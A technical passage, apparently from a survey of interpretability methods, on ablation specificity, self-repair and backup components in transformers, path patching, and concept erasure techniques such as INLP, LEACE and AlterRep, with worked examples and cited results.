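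Li and Subramani ran this comparison on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying who receives something, the multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They studied two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each example they estimated how much every unit mattered and took the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the units that made this list in at least half of the examples. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task A from ablating task B's circuit:

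$$\Delta_A^B = \mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing) - \mathrm{acc}_A(C_B).$$

The specificity gap for task A is the drop from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other tasks. With $n$ tasks in total,

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

They computed everything for two kinds of unit, using two methods of estimating importance: edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP).

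| Units in the circuit | Method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The first row shows that a circuit can pass a random control while being barely specific to its task. Ablating these circuits lowered accuracy much more than ablating random sets did, with a difference of more than half of the model's original accuracy. But ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. The second method's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

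The circuits were so unspecific mainly because they shared many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Every task probably depends on these blocks. In the Gemma models, some circuits were identical, so there could be no gap between them. Saturation may also contribute. If ablating any of the circuits removes nearly all of the MLP blocks, accuracy may fall to its floor every time, which would make the gap close to zero.

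Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Smaller units

Neuron circuits were far more specific but described each task less well. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered most on a typical example were in the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. On the task of identifying who receives something, ablating the neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy. A possible explanation comes from tests on Gemma 2 2B, where Li and Subramani found 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across the task's examples. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated these features, but ablating the features that mattered most on each individual example sharply lowered the probability of the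 right name. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

The ablations differed in the share of units removed as well as in the size of the units. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical neuron circuit contains about 1% of the neurons, while a circuit of heads and blocks contains about 10% of those components. Some of the extra specificity may therefore come from removing less. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%, the EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

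An ablation with a gap of 30 points can also have large side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. But ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. The gap measures how much more an ablation harms its target than other tasks, so it's best to report the harm to the other tasks as well.

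### Choosing the other task

The control task must be one where damage can be measured. Huang used simple addition as the control for copying, but the intact GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so ablation couldn't lower its accuracy. Huang therefore used log-probability for both tasks, because it can still fall when accuracy is 0% and can detect a loss of confidence when accuracy is near 100% and most answers stay the same.

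By this measure, ablating the five copying heads lowered performance on copying by 0.139 more than on addition. The effect on addition was 0.273, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. Random sets of heads showed a difference as large as 0.139 often enough to give p = 0.078. Huang then ran a larger test, after committing to report it, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The effect on copying again exceeded both random controls (p = 0.001). So the heads matter for copying, but the evidence doesn't show that they matter for copying specifically. In DistilGPT2, the heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

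Addition is an odd control for GPT-2 small, even when scored by log-probability, because the intact model can't add. If ablation lowers the log-probability of the right sum, that may only mean the model has become less likely to write digits. A task that the intact model performs well would be more informative.

When the variable is subject number, the best control tasks use the same sentences and need almost the same information. One could test whether the ablated model still gets the verb's tense right, or still correctly identifies whether the other noun in the sentence is singular or plural. Li and Subramani's comparison with tasks that don't involve agreement, such as addition and science questions, answers the broader question of whether a circuit is specific to grammar. A circuit could meet that standard and still carry the number of every noun in the sentence.

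### Predicting the wrong answer

Every comparison so far measures how much worse the model gets. A researcher who thinks that K computes z should also be able to predict what the model will output without K. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used a task unusually well suited to this. They gave Gemma 2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. A model that follows the pattern answers 7, while one that does ordinary addition answers 6.

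With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the pattern of adding one to the sum 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues traced this to six attention heads that seemed to carry the extra step from the examples to the new sum. They ablated the heads by replacing each head's output with the one it produces when the examples are ordinary sums. The model then gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Ablating six random heads instead changed little.

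The drop from 86% to 0% is weak evidence by itself, because an ablation that broke the model's arithmetic would also cause it. The switch to ordinary sums is much stronger evidence, because the model must still read both numbers, add them and write the result to get the ordinary sum right every time. A broken model that picked a digit at random would give the ordinary sum only about once in ten tries.

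The result didn't depend on the replacement rule either. Ye and colleagues tried three rules. Two of them use values from ordinary addition, one from a matching prompt and the other from an average over 100 prompts. Those values could have pushed the model towards the ordinary answer instead of just removing the extra step. The third rule, zero ablation, uses no values from ordinary addition, and it also gave 0% and 100%.

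The same pattern appeared in base-8 addition, where 25+16 is 43. The model does this task partly by adding in base 10 and then adjusting the digits. After the ablation, it left the base-10 digits unadjusted in all 300 test prompts. In 100 of those prompts, the answer is the same in both bases, so no adjustment was needed. The intact model had wrongly adjusted seven of these. The ablation therefore made the model more accurate on these 100 prompts, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

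Ye and colleagues also tested what the heads add by inserting their outputs from the off-by-one task into prompts such as "2=2, 3=?", where the natural answer is 3. Each head had a different effect. For example, one made the next number up more likely, and another made all larger digits more likely. The heads, together with three weaker ones, shifted the model towards answering one too high.

### How an ablation can pass every control and still remove too much

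The off-by-one result is unusually clean, but the six heads do more than add one. Ablating them also disrupted three other tasks: adding two, shifting the letters of multiple-choice answers, and a simple letter cipher. The heads' outputs change with the size of the shift, so "the shift that the examples call for" is a better description of what they carry than "add one". If Ye and colleagues had tested only the first task, every control would have supported the narrower description.

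The heads are also active in ordinary addition. When Ye and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from ordinary sums into the same kind of prompt, most of the heads had a meaningful effect, and together they favoured the correct number over the one below it. Ablating the heads also removes this contribution. The ablated model still scored perfectly on ordinary sums, but it may have become less confident in its answers.

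Controls can't establish that an ablation removed only the intermediate variable z. Suppose the ablated part, K, carries both z and another variable, w, and the task needs both. Random components of the same type in the same layer carry neither, so ablating them does no harm. A shuffled perturbation does little harm if later layers ignore arbitrary directions, and other tasks don't suffer if they need neither variable. K then passes all three controls, even though ablating it removed w along with z.

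Correctly predicting the output after an ablation narrows the possibilities to variables whose loss would lead to that output. In the off-by-one task, let z be the size of the shift and w a signal that the examples break the usual rules of arithmetic. A model that lost either would probably fall back on ordinary addition. The insertion test shows that the heads carry information about z, but they may also carry w. An ablation that returns the model to ordinary addition can't show whether they do.

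## Backup components and self-repair

Ablating K can leave the output almost unchanged even though the model relies on z. This can happen because z has a second source, or because later components change their outputs once K's output is gone. Researchers call this second effect self-repair, but the term covers two different things with opposite implications for how much z matters.

### Three cases with a misleading drop

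Suppose component K carries the subject's number and so adds 2 to the margin, which is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. One later component, L, also affects the margin, but only through subject number. A model with no information about number would therefore have a margin of 0.

| What L does | L's contribution, before and after ablating K | Margin, before and after | Drop | Drop if the model had no z at all |
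|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a second copy of z | 2, then 2 | 4, then 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Takes over when K is silent | 0, then 1.4 | 2, then 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Opposes K's signal | −1.4, then 0 | 0.6, then 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a later component responds only to whether the signal exceeds a threshold, a second copy can keep the signal above that threshold without K. Ablating K then causes no drop, even though K normally contributes to the signal.

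In the other two cases, the drop is 0.6 and L's contribution rises by 1.4, so those numbers can't distinguish them. But the model with the backup keeps most of its preference for the correct verb, while the model with the opposing component loses all of it. *The Hydra Effect* draws the same contrast with a toy model in which ablation never changes the output, either because a backup restores the signal or because a later component was already erasing it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure L's contribution both before and after the ablation.

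### Total and direct effects

The total effect of replacing K's output with $k$ is the change in the model's output when everything after K responds normally. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the values they had in the original run. With $R$ for those other components,

$$\text{total} = M_{K \leftarrow k}(x) - M(x), \qquad \text{direct} = M_{K \leftarrow k,\; R \leftarrow R(x)}(x) - M(x).$$

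An ordinary ablation measures K's total effect on a logit. The direct effect is easy to calculate because K's output is one term in the final sum. It equals the change in that term multiplied by the logit's row of the output matrix, with the final rescaling held fixed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the table, the direct effect is −2 in every row, and self-repair is 0 for the second copy and 1.4 for the other two.

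### How researchers found it

The first well-known case came from studying how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people receives something. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three "name mover" heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. When they ablated all three, the margin between the two names fell by only 5% because other heads now wrote the name. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, so second copies were not clearly distinct from components that take over after ablation. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that pushed the output away from the correct name.

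Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had trained the model to work with parts missing. *The Hydra Effect* showed that dropout isn't necessary, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it also compensated for ablations. Ablating an attention layer on prompts about facts often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP blocks had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Together, these two responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

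Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, with the model sometimes doing better without the head.

Part of the repair came from the rescaling before the final conversion to logits. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the scaling factor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no other component responds, the logit changes by

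$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{direct effect}.$$

For a logit of 15, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, this is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call this a rough guide. Much of the repair also came from a few MLP neurons that had been opposing the head, and these neurons varied between prompts. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

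### Opposition in the intact model

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found that such opposition is common in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, what each layer added to the stream tended to point partly against what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Scaling up one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and scaling it down had the reverse effect. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

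In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair generally consists of existing couplings between components, which an ablation merely reveals. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that carried slightly more than half of the margin between "true" and "false".

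They describe any value $v$ written into a core neuron as a dose of the true-or-false signal. If the neuron's value is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of +1 is the neuron's original value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint between them, which carries no information about truth.

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −2, well past the value for "false", and gives the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation with a balanced reference set gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. If another pair has values of 5 and 4.6, replacing the neuron's value with an average of 4 gives the first statement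 a dose of −4, because the pair's two values are so close together. Resampling from true and false statements gives a dose near +1 about half the time and near −1 the rest of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues saw doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value under mean ablation. When they applied the scale to two of GPT-2 small's name mover heads, the median dose under mean ablation was about 0 for both. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs with one head and 40% with the other. Self-repair may therefore vary between prompts partly because the ablation removed different amounts of signal.

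### The law and its limits

To see how later components respond, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and then give a later neuron $r$ the activation it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way. The resulting fall in the margin is the neuron's contribution, $E_r$. It changes almost linearly with the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

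The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the neuron contributes at a dose of 0, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the neuron responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight.

On true statements, the contribution of one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B fits a line of about −1.78 − 1.16λ, where λ is the dose. The contribution is −2.94 in the intact model (λ = 1), −1.78 at λ = 0 and −0.62 at λ = −1. Moving the core to its midpoint (λ = 0) raises the contribution by 1.16, which looks like repair. But the contribution stays negative throughout this range, so it still counts against the correct verdict.

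Of 81 directions that the core could affect, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they tested downstream of the name movers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five of the backup heads. One of the heads that write against the correct name had by far the steepest slope.

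Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear, though a quadratic curve fitted to the same three doses predicted the new points better. Zero ablation often pushes neurons beyond a dose of −1, where their values fall outside the natural range for the pair and the line no longer predicts well.

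As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the law also doesn't rule out components that do nothing in the intact model and switch on after an ablation. A negative slope doesn't mean that a component opposed the correct answer. For example, a head that contributes 1 − 0.2λ supports the answer at every dose from +1 to −1, and supports it more as the core's signal weakens. The same data could be described as a standing coupling or a gradual takeover.

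### Ablating again to find backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for components that matter more once a known part of the network is missing. They first remove a set of components $P$. Then they compare the effect of ablating another component, $u$, with and without $P$ in place:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{size of } u\text{'s effect without } P \;-\; \text{size of } u\text{'s effect with } P.$$

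The size is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigned higher probability. A high score suggests a backup.

Gong and colleagues prove that the second ablation can be necessary. While $P$ is working, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them.

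This method would separate the three cases in the table. A component that takes over when a researcher removes K has a larger effect than before and gets a positive score. A component that opposed K's signal has a smaller effect and gets a negative score. A second copy that only adds to the margin scores zero, because removing it lowers the margin by 2 with or without K. The copy gets a positive score only if it and K can each compensate for the other's removal.

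When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the known backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Unlike the Qwen neuron, the backups as a group already supported the correct name before the ablation and supported it more afterward. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

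The score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 75.8%. To test whether any equally damaging ablation would reveal the same heads, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth. The score then ranked the known backup higher only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance.

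They also tested whether the heads they found were responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Adding the eight heads to the circuit also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's, reducing the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. However, heads chosen only for their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although ablating them resembled ablating the known backups much less.

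The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the chosen heads to a circuit for copying repeated text worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest copying heads in only five. The method seems useful for producing candidates, which then need their own tests.

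Removing K along with one other head can also miss backups that have backups. If either of two heads can replace K completely, removing K and one of them changes nothing, so both backup heads score zero. A researcher would have to remove all three to see an effect.

### Does compensation belong in the answer?

*The Hydra Effect* asks whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produced it in the intact network or with the parts that compensate after an ablation. The answer depends on which counterfactual we mean. The total effect measures how this trained model's output would change if K's output were different, so it should include every response, even rescaling. The direct effect measures how much of the original output came straight from K. Neither effect always shows what the model would output without z.

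In the table's opposing case, the total effect is right. L opposes a signal it receives from K, so its opposition should disappear when z does. Measuring the direct effect would remove K's 2 but keep L at −1.4, so the margin would be −1.4 and the model would prefer the wrong verb. A model without subject number would have no preference.

When L takes over, the direct effect of −2 is right if L computes subject number itself. If L relies on another clue, such as the number of the nearest noun, its response is part of what the model would do without z, and the total effect is the better answer. Sentences like "the keys to the cabinet" help distinguish these cases, because a backup that uses the nearest noun will favour "is", while one that computes subject number will still favour "are". If the model holds a second copy of z, neither effect is right, and the researcher has to remove z from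 both places.

A more basic limitation is that the direct effect excludes a component's influence through later components. For example, a component in an early layer may compute whether the subject is singular or plural for a later head that chooses the verb. Its direct effect on the output could be zero even if the model depends on it completely, because freezing all the other components blocks this route along with any compensation.

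Path patching lets the researcher choose which routes to change. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace connections between heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Written out in full, its output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_1) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_3) + x_4.$$

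Normally all four copies of $x$ are the same input. Replacing only $x_1$ with another input tests whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, while the first layer's direct contribution, $f_0(x_3)$, stays the same.

To test K, a researcher could send its replacement value along the route through the head that chooses the verb, while holding a suspected backup at its original output. This tests a narrower counterfactual, namely what the model would output if this route carried a different value and the backup didn't respond. The researcher needs a reason for choosing what to freeze, because freezing a counterweight causes the same error as before. Rushing and Nanda suggest using path patching to limit unexpected responses, along with freezing the normalisation and avoiding zero ablation.

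### Reporting a null result

A small total effect supports the claim that the model can do without K on the prompts tested. To claim more than that, a researcher should also report K's direct effect, the changes in later components' contributions, and the results of further ablations with K already removed. The report should include the spread across prompts, because self-repair varies so much that large effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

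Suppose replacing K's output with a balanced mean lowers the verb margin by 0.05, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.05. The direct effect of this replacement is −0.80, so later components and rescaling make up 0.75. Of this, 0.55 comes from one head, L, which contributed almost nothing before the replacement. Ablating L alone also lowers the margin by 0.05, but ablating both lowers it by 0.90. The model can do without either component alone but relies heavily on the pair, so it would be wrong to report that it does not use subject number. A fair report would include this finding, all of these numbers, the replacement rule and the other components tested.

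If no second ablation has a large effect either, the researcher can rule out a backup among the components tested, unless two of them can replace each other. Groups of components may still matter, as with the attention blocks in MambaVision. Lepori and colleagues suspected that redundancy explained the small drops in subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium. A natural first test would be to ablate the circuits in both affected attention blocks together. A drop much larger than the sum of the separate drops would support their explanation. Another small drop could mean either that the number information was somewhere else or that the circuits had never carried it.

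## Erasing a variable from the representation compared with changing it

Ablating K removes w along with z. A researcher can instead leave every component running and edit an activation vector so that it no longer carries z, ideally while preserving w. How well this works depends on how much z and w overlap in the vector and on whether a vector without z makes sense.

### Projecting a variable out

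*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), originally to remove gender from word representations. A researcher trains a linear probe for z and removes the component of each activation vector $h$ that lies along the probe's weight vector. A new probe can often still find z along another direction, so the researcher trains one on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing the most common value. After 35 rounds, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear probe still reached 85.0%. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use z after INLP.

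Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, adapted INLP to test what a model uses. They erased a property from the vectors that BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, uses to predict words, and measured the loss of accuracy. They ran two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the model back the correct label for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage, although the label may also make up for something else that the erasure removed.

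Erasing a property can show that it doesn't matter to a model's predictions, even when probes can decode it. Probes could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet erasing that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Large drops in accuracy are harder to interpret, because they may result from how much was removed. Erasing each word's grammatical role cut accuracy from 94% to 7%, but this meant removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector. Removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%.

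In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to subject-verb agreement. BERT relied on number information that linear probes could find, but it used separate directions for nouns and verbs. A researcher who erases number with a probe trained on verbs may therefore leave it intact in the subject noun. The information moved from the subject to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words.

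### Removing less

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that stops every linear probe from detecting z. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of z, or equivalently when no entry of the vector covaries with z. For a two-valued z, let $c$ be the covariance of the activation with z, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible here) and $\mu$ their mean. The edit is then

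$$r(h) = h - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

It removes one direction, where INLP may need dozens. For 18 part-of-speech labels in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original BERT experiments with both methods. The intact model's accuracy was 94.1%.

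| Property erased | Accuracy after INLP | After as many random directions | Accuracy after LEACE | After as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. For grammatical role, the control removed 779 random directions, enough to erase all 768 dimensions, so it couldn't have shown that the chosen directions were special. With LEACE, removing the chosen directions always did more harm than removing random ones, but the estimated effect of losing grammatical role fell from 85 percentage points with INLP to 7 with LEACE.

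Belrose and colleagues found a similar gap when they erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Random erasure did not change the loss. If LEACE's figure is about right, about 60% of the increase with the older eraser came from damage to information other than part of speech.

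### When z and w are correlated

Even the smallest edit aimed at one variable can damage another. For example, an activation might have two entries, $(z, w)$, where $z$ is the grammatical number of the subject and $w$ is that of the noun nearest the verb, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. In ordinary text the two usually agree, say 90% of the time.

Setting the first entry to zero would remove z and leave w unchanged. But a probe could still predict z from w with 90% accuracy, so an erasure method has to remove more than the first entry. INLP might remove the first entry, then train a second probe that predicts z from w. Removing that probe's direction as well leaves $(0, 0)$. If the model chose its verbs using only the nearest noun, erasing both entries would destroy its performance, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it used the subject's number.

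LEACE does less damage, but it distorts w and does not fully remove z. With $c = (1, 0.8)$, the formula gives $(0,\; w - 0.8z)$. When both nouns are plural, the second entry falls from 1 to 0.2. When the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular, it falls from −1 to −1.8. The second entry averages 0 for both values of z, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. However, it takes a different value for each of the four combinations of z and w (0.2, −1.8, 1.8 and −0.2), so a nonlinear function could still recover z perfectly.

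Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP can go wrong from its first step. They prove that even when z's own entry allows perfect accuracy, a probe trained to maximise its margin will also use w if w happens to separate the examples closest to the boundary. Suppose the probe's direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Projecting it out turns the second entry into $0.64w - 0.48z$. If the features can vary in strength, an input at $(2, 1)$ ends up with −0.32 there, so a model that reads only w now gets the wrong sign. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. Erasing gender makes the classifier start using it, and a researcher using amnesic probing would take the resulting drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifier had used gender before the erasure.

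In their experiments, INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as the correlation grew, until the classifier performed at chance. If w is known and labelled, a researcher can reduce the problem by fitting the eraser on sentences where z and w are independent. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes another option, SPLINCE, which erases z while preserving the representation's covariance with a chosen task label. Subject number may be an easier case than gender and profession. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that LEACE finds a single direction that holds much of the information about verb number, and that removing it leaves other information relatively intact.

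### Writing in the opposite value

AlterRep starts from INLP's probes but changes the variable instead of deleting it. Let $h_N$ be what INLP leaves of an activation, and let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the probes' directions, scaled to length 1. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, build two versions of the activation, which amount to

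$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha\sum_i \lvert\langle h, u_i\rangle\rvert\, u_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha\sum_i \lvert\langle h, u_i\rangle\rvert\, u_i$$

Every probe classifies the first version as positive and the second as negative. $\alpha$ controls how strong the edit is, and setting $\alpha = 0$ is the same as erasing the variable with INLP.

They tested whether BERT keeps track of where relative clauses end. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses this boundary, editing its representation to mark the verb as inside the clause should make the verb agree with "officers". They trained the probes on past-tense sentences, where most verbs look the same in the singular and plural, so the edit was unlikely to change number directly. Every layer encoded the boundary, but only edits in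 the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) distinguishes erasing a variable, which tests whether the variable is necessary, from setting it, which tests whether a predicted effect follows.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared erasing a variable with changing it, using subject-verb agreement in BERT. The model fills in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target variable z is the subject's grammatical number, and the non-target variable w is the number of the noun just before the verb when that noun isn't the subject.

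To check what an intervention did, they trained separate validation probes for z and w on sentences that they hadn't used to build the interventions. They chose these sentences so that z and w were independent, which stops the probe for one variable from relying on the other variable. In the data used to build the interventions, z and w kept their natural correlation, as they would in most studies.

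Completeness compares the validation probe's probabilities for z with a target. After a change to plural, the target is 100% plural. After an erasure it is 50% plural and 50% singular. With $\hat p$ for the probability of plural after the intervention,

$$C_{\text{change to plural}} = \hat p, \qquad C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - 2\,\lvert \hat p - 0.5\rvert$$

So if the probe gives plural 80% after an erasure, completeness is 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for w move. If they go from $q$ to $\hat q$,

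$$S = 1 - \frac{\lvert \hat q - q\rvert}{\max(q,\, 1-q)}$$

where the denominator is the largest move possible. Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test sentences and define reliability as their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$. The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well by being perfectly selective.

These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

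| Method | What it does to z | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes it, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
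| RLACE | Erases it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal prevents even the best linear probe from predicting the variable. The three nonlinear methods adjust the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the variable's other value. These methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasure methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

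AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so a failure to find the right directions can't explain the gap between them. Canby and colleagues suggest that there is no natural state for erasure to produce. In the example, changing the subject's number corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence corresponds to a subject with no number.

They also acknowledge that the validation probes never saw erased activations during training, so the probes may be unreliable on them. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, but the score doesn't show whether that value was the correct one. If it usually was, INLP left information behind, but if it was unrelated to the correct value, the probe may only have been reacting to an unfamiliar vector. Comparing the probe's predictions with the true labels would help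 separate these cases. Some information probably remained in nonlinear form, because INLP's completeness was higher when the validation probes were linear.

A high completeness score is also easier to reach with AlterRep, which only has to push an activation far enough past a boundary, than with erasure, which has to leave the probe balanced at 50%. But this difference doesn't make erasure a good test of the model. BERT wasn't trained on erased activations either, so its response to them may be no more meaningful than the probe's.

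BERT's answers support AlterRep more directly. Accuracy was 98.6% without intervention, and AlterRep brought it close to zero at most settings. A model that had only lost the subject's number should still choose correctly about half the time on balanced data, so general damage can't easily explain this result. But the last layer at the verb's position feeds directly into the prediction. Number information there may describe the verb BERT is about to produce rather than the subject it read earlier, and reversing it would reverse the answer in either case.

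The selectivity scores cover only one non-target variable, w, which appears in only about a sixth of the test sentences. AlterRep's score of 0.72 shows that changing z also disturbed w noticeably. The change could have disturbed tense or word meaning as well without affecting the score.

### Erasing and replacing along the same direction

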